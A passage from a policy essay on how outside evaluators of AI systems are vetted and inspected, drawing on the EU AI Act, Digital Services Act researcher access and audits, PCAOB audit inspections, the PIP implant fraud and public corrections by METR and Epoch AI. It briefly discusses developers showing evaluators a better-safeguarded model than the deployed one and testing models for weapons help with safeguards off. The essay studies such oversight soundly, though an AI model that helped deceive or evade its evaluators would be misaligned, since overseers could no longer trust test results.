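The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its senior managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The body also may not do consultancy or other work that could conflict with its independent judgement.

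**Competence.** A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI and the Act's requirements. If it uses contractors, its own staff must be able to judge their work.

A notified body must have appropriate liability insurance, unless its member state accepts the liability or does the assessments itself. Article 31 does not set an amount.

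Accreditation can support an application, but the national authority decides and can accept other evidence. The Act's independence requirements are stricter than the Code's, although similar bodies that assess medical devices have had serious failures.

Notified bodies will assess only some high-risk systems, mainly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, by contrast, normally does its own conformity assessment. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

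Frontier models themselves fall outside this route because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. A notified body can judge a high-risk system against its intended purpose. If a company builds a diagnostic device on a frontier model, the body can check whether the device is safe and accurate enough for patients. It does not have to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that is outside the device's intended purpose.

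### A ten-person non-profit

A hypothetical Brussels non-profit with ten staff tests whether models could help people make biological weapons. One of its engineers left Developer A eight months ago and owns shares in A that she cannot yet sell. The non-profit accepts no money from developers, but it has an access agreement with A.

**Under the Code**, the non-profit could probably evaluate A's next model. The Code's definition of independence applies to the organisation, and one employee's shares do not make the non-profit financially dependent on A. It would need a conflict-of-interest policy that kept her off the project, and the other nine would need enough skill and experience to do the work without her. If it later accepted €600,000 from A, 40% of its €1.5 million budget, it could hardly claim to be independent.

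If the non-profit evaluated a rival, Developer B, the Code's definition would not cover her shares in A. But bad news about B might raise the value of those shares, so the non-profit should keep her off that project too.

**Under Article 92**, the non-profit's chances of being appointed are less certain. Experts must be independent of every provider, so testing B instead of A would not solve the problem. The access agreement counts as a contract, and the Commission could also consider the engineer's shares and recent job. The Commission might still appoint the non-profit if the engineer took no part and the agreement with A had ended. Waiting another four months would take her old job outside the minimum 12-month period, but she would still own the shares, and the Commission may look further back.

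Only individuals can be members of the scientific panel, so the non-profit could not join, but its biologists could apply. The engineer would have a weaker case, because she would have to declare her shares, and any continuing agreement with A about those shares might count as a contract that affected her independence.

The non-profit would probably not qualify as a **notified body** today. Article 31 sets no minimum size, but ten specialists in biological risks would struggle to cover the legal, administrative and technical knowledge needed to assess, say, a face-recognition system. The non-profit would also have to buy insurance and show that the engineer's shares could not influence an assessment. Even if it qualified, notified-body status would not entitle it to test A's frontier model for biological risks.

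## Vetted researchers and platform auditors under the EU Digital Services Act

The AI Act's routes for outside evaluators are too new to have much of a record, but the EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms and search engines. That law has two schemes for deciding which outsiders may examine a large technology company. Under Article 40, a public regulator vets researchers who want the company's internal data. Under Article 37, the company hires its own auditor, which must meet rules on independence and expertise.

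Both schemes cover only services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The Commission designates these services and enforces the law against them, while national authorities supervise smaller ones (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the total to 28 (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a user's question. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so both schemes will soon apply to a leading AI developer, though they will cover its product rather than its models.

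### What a vetted researcher has to show

Most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven criteria, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the evidence needed to meet them. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an early application that failed on five of the seven. Their team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election.

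| Criterion | What the applicant provides | The Dutch team's result |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract or similar proof | Failed, because the documents were in the wrong language |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration that covers the project | Failed, with too little explanation |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, amount, type and duration, including pending grants | Apparently passed |
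| Security and confidentiality | The risks, the safeguards and, for example, a commitment letter from the organisation | Failed, with too little proof |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for needing this data for this period | Failed, with too little justification |
| Purpose | A plan to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them | Apparently passed |
| Publication | A commitment to publish the results free of charge | Failed, because the team did not explain well enough what it could publish without exposing personal data |

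The DSA takes its definition of a research organisation from EU copyright law. It covers universities, and also other bodies whose main goal is scientific research if they are non-profit, reinvest their profits in research or have an officially recognised public-interest mission. METR could argue that it qualifies, but a commercial evaluator such as Irregular would find that much harder. The scheme seems even narrower in practice. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that only researchers at academic institutions can apply.

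The independence rule covers commercial interests relevant to the project, but sets no shareholding threshold or cooling-off period. Applicants only have to disclose their funding, and no source is forbidden outright. Both rules are looser than those for accountants, but the Dutch team's refusal suggests that a one-line declaration of independence may not be enough.

The regulator can have the company send the data to the researcher, or it can require a secure processing environment, a closed system in which researchers analyse the data without taking it away. The environment's operator must log every access and provide enough computing power for the research. The company may not restrict the researcher's analytical tools unless the regulator's terms include the restriction. AI evaluators would like the same freedom for their test harnesses.

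Applicants have difficulty showing that a data request is proportionate because they have never seen the data. It can include what individual users saw, how the platform moderates content and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Platforms must publish catalogues of such data to help researchers, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial.

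The DSA requires vetted researchers to promise to publish their results, whereas evaluators of frontier models usually have to negotiate for permission to publish.

None of the seven criteria directly measures the applicant's skill, and university affiliation serves as a proxy for it. That is tolerable for platform data, since other academics will probably criticise a poor analysis, but it would be a serious gap in a scheme for testing models.

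### Who decides, and how a platform can object

A researcher may apply to the regulator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base, but only the second makes the decision. The Dutch team applied at home and expected Dutch administrative law to govern the case, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was a non-binding opinion and the whole procedure took place under Irish law. The team failed to prove its members' university employment because the Irish regulator accepts documents only in English or Irish.

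If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand that gives the dates and method of access. The platform can ask for a change only if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It cannot use either ground to object to the researcher personally. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, though they may justify tighter security.

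A platform that loses can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline to take part and cannot be bound by the outcome. Either side can also go to court.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend with reasons |
| Platform asks for a change | 15 days |
| Regulator decides on the change | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
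| Mediation begins | 20 working days after the platform asks |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days after it begins |

A dispute that ran to every time limit would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks. That is slow but tolerable for a study of a past election. An AI evaluator who started the same process when a developer announced a model would still be waiting long after its release.

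### The first year of applications

The Dutch team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. It received a refusal on 19 February 2026, roughly on time.

The national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained access by then, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, though a Commission official said regulators were getting closer after a difficult start. In mid-September, Weller said the regulators had still not approved any applications.

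Many of the 49 were probably still under review, since regulators question applicants in several rounds. But the normal limit of 80 working days, counted from 19 May, ended in early September. Unless the regulators were counting from later, completed versions, all of those applications were past the limit by the time Weller spoke.

Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose application was refused, put much of the blame on themselves. They applied before the regulators had published guidance, and they prepared the application as they would have for a research grant. They now describe the process as a legal procedure in which the university is the real applicant. The university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff must be involved from the start, and a team from two universities also needs a contract on who is liable for a leak. Researchers who want to compare platforms must file a separate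 application for each one. Goanta and Iamnitchi still defend strict safeguards because the data concerns elections and other sensitive matters, and they point out that every incomplete application lengthens the queue at one small national authority.

I blame the scheme more than they do. Two of the three members had taken part in a pilot project on implementing Article 40, so they were probably among the best-informed applicants. If they could not tell what proof the regulator wanted, the criteria were too vague or the guidance came too late.

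The platforms under study supply the data themselves, so approving a researcher will not settle whether it is reliable. Victor Alamercery, who works on the scheme at the Commission, told a Paris conference in November that researchers will need to cross-check the data against sources such as advertising registers and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. A law firm's article on Mondaq notes that the Irish regulator can end a researcher's access if she no longer meets the conditions for vetting.

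### When the platform does the vetting

Article 40(12) leaves platforms to vet researchers who want access to public data, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers at non-profits can apply even if they don't belong to a research organisation, according to *Researchers’ access to data, pursuant to Article 40*, a page by the Romanian regulator ANCOM.

This gives a rough comparison between a company and a public authority as gatekeeper. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Security can hardly have been the reason, because anyone could buy equivalent access from X for $5,000 a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X also rejected researchers who could not prove beyond doubt that they would use the data only to study systemic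 risks. The Commission replied that researchers do not have to prove this, according to the German outlet Netzpolitik (*Digital Services Act*).

By September 2026 the regulators had granted no approvals, so on numbers alone they had done no better than X. In the same decision, the Commission treated more than two months as an undue delay by a platform, while the regulators allow themselves about 16 weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulators, because they handle far more sensitive data and had been vetting for less than a year. The better argument for public vetting is that a regulator has nothing to fear from the research, must give reasons for its decisions, and answers to the courts.

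Researchers also have legal remedies when a platform obstructs their access to data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for such obstruction. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before the Hungarian elections, and confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue. In July the Commission accepted X's promises to vet researchers faster and stop charging them for access. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that these promises will last, and notes that a tracker of applications had recorded no researcher to whom X gave direct access.

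AI evaluators generally have no such right to enforce if a developer turns them away. If Anthropic ends METR's access, for example, METR can publish a complaint, but it cannot ask a court for six more months of access.

### Auditors whom the platform hires

Article 37 requires each designated company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The company chooses the auditor, subject to these rules:

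- **Other services.** The auditor may not have sold the company non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- **Length of engagement.** It may not audit the same company under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.
- **Fees.** Its fee may not depend on the result.
- **Competence.** It needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and proven objectivity and professional ethics.

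The first rule covers only services "related to the audited matters", so a consultancy could earn far more from the company for tax advice than for the audit and still comply. Ten years is also a long time to depend on one client. No public authority has to approve the auditor in advance, so in practice the company is the first to judge whether a firm's expertise is "proven".

The rules on access and reporting are better. The company must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and may not hamper the work. It can remove confidential material from the published report, but it must send regulators the full version with its reasons for the removals. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will change or justify making no changes.

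### What the audits found

The first reports came out in late 2024, and the third round was arriving in December 2026. Large accounting and consulting firms have done the audits. For the third round, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) lists KPMG as the auditor of TikTok, Deloitte as the auditor of the fashion retailer Shein, and FTI Consulting as the auditor of Pornhub and the marketplace AliExpress.

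Some of these auditors have been tough on the companies that pay them. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, and rejected its argument that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites. When AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as "very low", FTI replied that the company had not shown that its safeguards worked well enough against illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. But Pornhub still had no site-wide age checks after two bad ratings, because auditors can only report failures and must leave enforcement to others.

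Auditors in the third round often gave no opinion on matters that regulators were already investigating. KPMG declined to assess TikTok's measures on protecting minors, on transparency and on the tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven risks at Shein. The auditors explained that they could not see information held by the investigators. This is a weak excuse, since an auditor could report what its own evidence shows and state what it lacked. Readers therefore learn least from the audits about the issues that most concern regulators. Any compulsory audit of AI developers should forbid auditors from withholding an opinion because a matter is under investigation. Otherwise, an official inquiry into a developer's containment failures would also remove containment from that year's audit.

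The reports are also becoming harder to compare from year to year. In 2026 Meta merged its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, which cut the page count by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub and Shein also changed their measures. Scott and Jahangir stress that the documents do not address whether a service keeps its users safe.

Platforms also decide what their risk reports cover. Between late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used its Grok chatbot to alter photos of real people, and the altered images included at least 23,000 of child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although it was part of the platform. One report called the spread of such images a "low risk item". An auditor who checks only the risks a company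 lists will miss the ones it left out, and an AI auditor who works from a developer's own safety framework could make the same mistake.

### Applying the schemes to AI models

Tlaie and Farrell cite the Act's audits, which include access to source code and all relevant data, as a precedent for deeper outside evaluation of general-purpose models. A common objection is that too few evaluators and institutions exist to make such evaluation compulsory. Tlaie and Farrell reply that delay would entrench weak practices, and suggest starting with frontier models or the riskiest uses. Article 40's first year gives the objection some support, because the legal right took effect before regulators and universities were ready to use it. But waiting would not have helped much, since Goanta and Iamnitchi learned what a good application needs by submitting a bad one.

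Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued in February 2026 that the Commission should designate chatbots as search engines. Six months later the Commission designated ChatGPT's search feature, which had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, nearly three times the threshold.

A vetted researcher could therefore soon ask OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT gave teenagers advice on self-harm, or for the results of an A/B test of a safety feature. She would probably have to work in a secure environment, since people tell chatbots very private things. She could not use Article 40 to find out whether the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, because the scheme grants only data and she would need to question the model at length, perhaps with its safeguards off. Records of ordinary conversations show what users asked for and received, which may be very different from what a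 determined attacker could get.

A version for AI models would need to select evaluators for skill. Under the present criteria, a university department that had never run an AI agent could qualify more easily than Irregular, even though a university post doesn't show that someone can elicit a dangerous capability. The regulator could keep the rules on funding, independence and publication, and replace the affiliation requirement with a proficiency test or a record of similar evaluations.

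The timing would also have to change, because the Act grants vetted status for one research project at a time, which cannot work when an evaluator has two weeks before a release. A regulator could instead vet evaluators in advance for a kind of test, with the status lasting perhaps two years. It would then only have to order access to each new model. The two narrow grounds for objection could stay the same, with deadlines of days.

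Even then, one authority might have to do most of the work. Ireland became the bottleneck because the platforms were based there. The same could happen in California, where many of the leading AI developers are based and the agency that will designate evaluators received no new money to do it.

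## Inspecting evaluators and correcting their errors

Approval is based on what an evaluator could do when it applied. Two years later, the evaluator may have lost its best engineer, kept using an outdated method, or learned which findings keep it on good terms with a developer. Someone therefore also has to review its finished reports, which no public body yet does routinely for evaluations of frontier models.

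### Who could check an evaluator's work

| Overseer | What it can examine | What it can do about a bad report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inspectorate | Any report and the evidence behind it, if the law gives it a right of entry | Publish its findings, fine the evaluator, or revoke its licence | Politicians control its budget and leadership |
| Accreditation body | Methods, records and sample reports within the accredited scope | Demand corrections, or withdraw the accreditation | The evaluator pays for the visits and usually knows when they will happen |
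| Professional association | Complaints, and whatever evidence members hand over | Reprimand or expel a member | Its members fund it, and someone it expels can often go on working |
| Rival evaluator | Published reports, and the raw evidence if the developer agrees | Repeat the test and publish any disagreement | It may be a competitor or a friend |
| Court | Almost any relevant document, once somebody sues | Award damages | It acts years later, and only if someone can show harm |

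Rival evaluators are the most likely to have the skills to check another evaluator's work, but only a public inspectorate could compel access to the evidence before anyone is harmed. The two would work best together, because an inspectorate could order a second evaluator to repeat part of the first one's work, much as independent staff repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

### What the American audit inspectors found

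Until 2002, American audit firms mostly reviewed one another. Shortly before Arthur Andersen collapsed, its competitor Deloitte reviewed it and found its quality controls adequate. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

PCAOB inspectors visit a firm every year if it has 100 or more such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. They review a sample of its audits, concentrating on areas such as revenue. The most widely used result is the share of these audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the rates for the six largest firms:

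| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Smaller firms did no better. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half of the 2024 audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the rate for audits of brokerage firms was 66% in 2025.

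The deficiency rate across all of Grant Thornton's audits is probably lower than a third, because inspectors choose most audits by risk. The sample is also small. With only 27 audits, a single one moves the rate by almost four percentage points. A deficiency is a flaw in the audit's evidence, and the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a company's accounts may be correct even where the audit was deficient. An AI inspectorate should likewise judge evaluators on their evidence. If an evaluator declares a model harmless after two days of poor elicitation, its work is deficient even if the model is harmless.

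The steep fall in 2025 has aroused suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the combined rate for the four biggest firms dropped from 20% to 8%, whereas the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. The post puts the odds that chance explains EY's improvement at 1 in 6,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB also dated its reports on EY and PwC weeks later than those on the other two firms, which could mean that EY and PwC had persuaded the board to drop some findings.

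The post acknowledges that this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The odds rule out luck, but a change in how inspectors choose audits could still explain the improvement. BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence, also improved a lot. I would not conclude from these figures that the firms got better or that the inspectors got weaker. The figures do show that a deficiency rate depends on the inspector as well as the firm.

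Research gives better evidence that inspection helps. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that kept the American inspectors out. Those open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more often doubted publicly whether a client would survive. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found little sign that companies used the inspection reports to choose an auditor. Inspection seems to work mainly because auditors know that someone may read their files, so an AI scheme should not count on developers to drop evaluators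 with poor inspection results, and some developers might even prefer such evaluators.

One PCAOB rule would suit AI evaluators well. When inspectors criticise a firm's quality controls, the board keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and can publish it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. In March 2026, the PCAOB (2026) published withheld parts of an earlier report under this rule. The same rule could apply to an AI evaluator with a leaky test environment, but with days to fix the problem instead of a year.

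### The breast implants that passed inspection

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, never examined the business records and never ordered a test of the implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told the police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

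French officials found the industrial silicone in 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A court in Marseille later sent Mas to prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. A German patient who sued it argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud, but the Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They did have to act on any evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021, more than a decade after the implants came off the market, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

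In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits to manufacturers. It also gained a role, alongside experts from other member states, in assessing the notified bodies themselves. A 2017 regulation required notified bodies to make surprise visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Too few notified bodies qualified under the new rules in time, and in 2023 the EU had to extend the deadlines for many existing medical devices to 2027 or 2028.

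PIP showed its inspectors one product and sold another. An AI developer could do the same by giving an evaluator a model with stronger safeguards than the one it releases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they evaluate matches the deployed one. An evaluator could partly check this after the release by buying an ordinary account and repeating some of its tests, and the inspectorate could then check whether the evaluator had done so. Because an evaluator given three weeks' notice would have time to alter its logs, the inspectorate should also sometimes arrive unannounced and ask for the logs of a finished job.

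### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that an inspectorate back-checks 10% of reports and that a back-check catches a false report 80% of the time. An evaluator that misreports then has an 8% chance of getting caught. If it keeps its gain *G* either way and pays a penalty *P* only when caught, the penalty deters it if

$$0.10 \times 0.80 \times P > G \quad\Rightarrow\quad P > 12.5\,G$$

If a lenient report would win the evaluator a new contract with $200,000 of profit, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million. Many small evaluators could not pay that, and raising a fine above the value of everything an evaluator owns does not deter it any further.

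An evaluator that loses its licence also loses its future work, which is usually worth much more than any fine it could pay. The table is based on an evaluator that expects to earn $1 million in profit a year for ten years, with no adjustment for interest.

| Penalty if caught | Average cost of misreporting | Does it outweigh a $200,000 gain? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 fine | $4,000 | No |
| $1 million fine | $80,000 | No |
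| Loss of a licence worth $10 million | $800,000 | Yes |
| Loss of the same licence, but in only one case out of four | $200,000 | It breaks even |

The last row describes the realistic danger. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant audit firms from five to four, giving officials good reason to avoid destroying another. California would face the same problem if it had only a few licensed evaluators, so suspending a licence for one type of test would be a more credible threat than revoking it entirely.

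The threat of losing a licence also fails to deter employees who are about to leave the evaluator. An engineer who expects to join the developer next month has little reason to care if the evaluator loses its licence, so the inspectorate should be able to bar individuals too.

More checking reduces the penalty needed. If the inspectorate back-checked half of all reports, the multiplier would fall from 12.5 to 2.5. Checking that many would be too expensive for routine tests, but probably not for the few reports on which the release of a dangerous model depends.

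The evaluator must not know in advance which reports the inspectorate will choose, because it could then be careful only with those. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included altering old audit files after its staff had obtained the PCAOB's secret lists of upcoming inspections.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they back-check a tenth of reports and wrongly condemn 5% of the honest ones they check, an honest evaluator that writes 20 reports a year has nearly a 10% chance of a false accusation each year. The error rate could be higher in AI evaluation, where skilled teams can disagree in good faith. Before the inspectorate revokes a licence, it should have a different team repeat the check and let the evaluator see and answer the evidence.

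### Two corrections made in public

Penalties do not correct mistakes that an evaluator does not know it has made. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its time horizon estimates, which measure the length of task that a model completes half the time. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

The software that fits METR's success curves had included a penalty on steep ones, so all of the curves came out slightly too shallow. A made-up example shows why this flattered strong models. Suppose that a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and that the curve passes through this point. With slope *β*, the horizon in hours is

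$$h = 4 \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

A slope of 1 gives 16 hours, but a slope of 0.8 gives almost 23 hours. The suite has few tasks long enough to rule out the shallower curve.

METR does not say who found the mistake. It recorded the correction in the dated list of updates on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also links to the analysis code and raw data. A capable outsider could have used these to find the penalty term, and can now check that the new figures follow from the data. METR also reported how other reasonable choices would change its results. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. This is twice the effect of the mistake, so readers learned more from the discussion of uncertainty than from the correction.

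METR's openness has let METR and its critics check each other's claims. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* used METR's public repository to identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in one part of an earlier test, and found that 21 of them had public tasks or public solutions that a model might have seen in training. METR later found that removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, which partly answers the criticism.

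The second correction, to FrontierMath, was much larger. This set of very hard mathematics problems is partly owned by OpenAI and run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In 2024 a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After people had checked the problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12 (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*), together 42% of the original 350.

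Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models' scores on a mathematics test rose across the board after errors in the test were corrected, though their ranking stayed similar. A wrong answer key can mark a correct answer as a failure, so the old scores had understated the models' ability. The same kind of error would be more serious in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, because it could make a dangerous model look safe.

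The gap between 5% and 42% also suggests that back-checks can miss many errors. The problem set changed between the two reviews, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But if the first review caught only 5 of every 42 errors, its catch rate was about 12%, well below the 80% used in the calculation above. At 12%, the penalty for misreporting would have to be more than 80 times the gain. A mathematician who repeats another's check in the same way may miss the same errors, so a good back-check should use a different method.

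The public can hardly have found most of these errors, because only 12 of the 338 remaining problems are public. Epoch found them because it still had the problems and kept working on them, and it was free to say it had been wrong. It also left the old version available, so readers can see what changed.

Confidential evaluations usually lack most of this. Outsiders have no code or data in which to find a mistake, and the evaluator may have lost access to the model by the time it suspects one. It may also need the developer's permission to publish a correction. If the original report was secret, people who relied on its conclusion may never hear that it was wrong. Three contract terms would help without exposing any secrets:

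- The evaluator keeps the logs and code in a form that an inspector can rerun.
- The developer keeps the tested version of the model for a fixed period and lets the evaluator return to it.
- The evaluator may announce, without permission, that it has withdrawn or changed a conclusion.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) draws on a survey of 152 people who worked on audits of algorithms, such as those used in hiring, and interviews with ten leaders in the field. It recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings so that other auditors can review them, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly with accreditation. It also recommends that auditors involve the people whom a system might harm, and that companies report harm in a standard way.

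The last idea is still especially relevant, because inspectors can compare an audit with reports of real harm. If an evaluator praised a developer's monitoring in March and the monitoring missed an attack in May, the inspectorate should review the March report first. California's advisers want developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also want to extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who may know long before any harm appears that an audit was careless.

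Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards, inspect auditors, revoke their credentials, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a private body, it could pay more than a government does, which would help it recruit people who could otherwise work for a developer. It could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

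The paper also proposes safeguards against capture of this body. Its money would come from several sources, much of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would be able to appoint and remove board members. The last safeguard looks wise because one administration recently replaced almost the whole board of the PCAOB. But governments that disagree could leave seats empty for years, so the rules would need to let members stay until they are replaced.

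Such a body needs new laws, which could take years. Until then, the paper suggests that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality. One useful measure is how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Researchers could start measuring this now with old transcripts and a few willing evaluators, although developers who funded the studies would have a conflict of interest.

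Shared methods would make all of these checks easier. If evaluators used common log formats and some common tasks, an inspector could rerun a test without first spending a week learning unfamiliar software. But an error in a shared method, such as a faulty answer key in a biology test, would mislead every evaluator that used it, and their matching results would look like confirmation. Evaluators should therefore share formats freely but keep some tasks and methods of their own.

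Courts could hold evaluators liable for negligent reports. A developer can usually sue for breach of contract, but suing is harder for outsiders who relied on the report. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that, in general, only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary negligence in a financial audit, though people the auditor specifically meant to influence may still sue over negligent misstatements. A hospital that bought an AI system because of a published evaluation might therefore have no claim. A local academic told the television station KERO that California's new laws make auditors liable if they fail to flag a serious problem. However, KERO's story also describes a ban on later employment that lawmakers removed before AB 1405 passed, so it is not a reliable guide to the enacted text.

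Wider liability would give victims a remedy, but unlimited liability would ruin small evaluators over honest errors and might lead them to avoid the most dangerous subjects. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practice. That seems a fair compromise if "established practice" includes keeping the evidence and correcting known mistakes. It would protect an evaluator that tested carefully but got the wrong answer, but not one that never read its transcripts. Lawmakers could also cap liability and link the cap to compulsory insurance, so that victims receive some compensation and the evaluator stays in business.

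### Who inspects the inspector?

One objection to inspecting evaluators is that the chain of inspectors would never end. If evaluators need an inspector because they may be biased or incompetent, the inspector seems to need one for the same reason, and so does whoever inspects the inspector.

Cost is not the difficulty. If each level rechecked a tenth of the work below it, even an endless series would add only

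$$0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

or about 11%, to the cost of the original evaluations. The difficulty is trust, because every real chain stops somewhere and the last overseer has nobody above it.

Questions get easier at each higher level of oversight. An evaluator has to find out whether a model can help make a weapon, which takes biologists and engineers. An inspector has to find out whether the evaluator's evidence supports its report, which takes fewer such experts. A legislator only has to ask how many reports the inspectorate checked, what it found and what it did next, and a journalist or a voter can understand the answers. The final overseers therefore don't need technical skill, as long as they can see those answers and remove whoever runs the inspectorate.

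In American accounting, the PCAOB answers to the SEC, the SEC to Congress, and Congress to the voters. This chain does not guarantee strict inspection, because voters may elect politicians who want less of it. But the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor, and outsiders could question the sudden improvement of 2025 only because these reports were public.

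They could not settle the matter, because the same law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by publishing how many of its staff's findings its board had removed, for which evaluators and on what general grounds. This would let the public see whether the inspectorate had started to protect the evaluators it was supposed to check, without exposing any model secrets.
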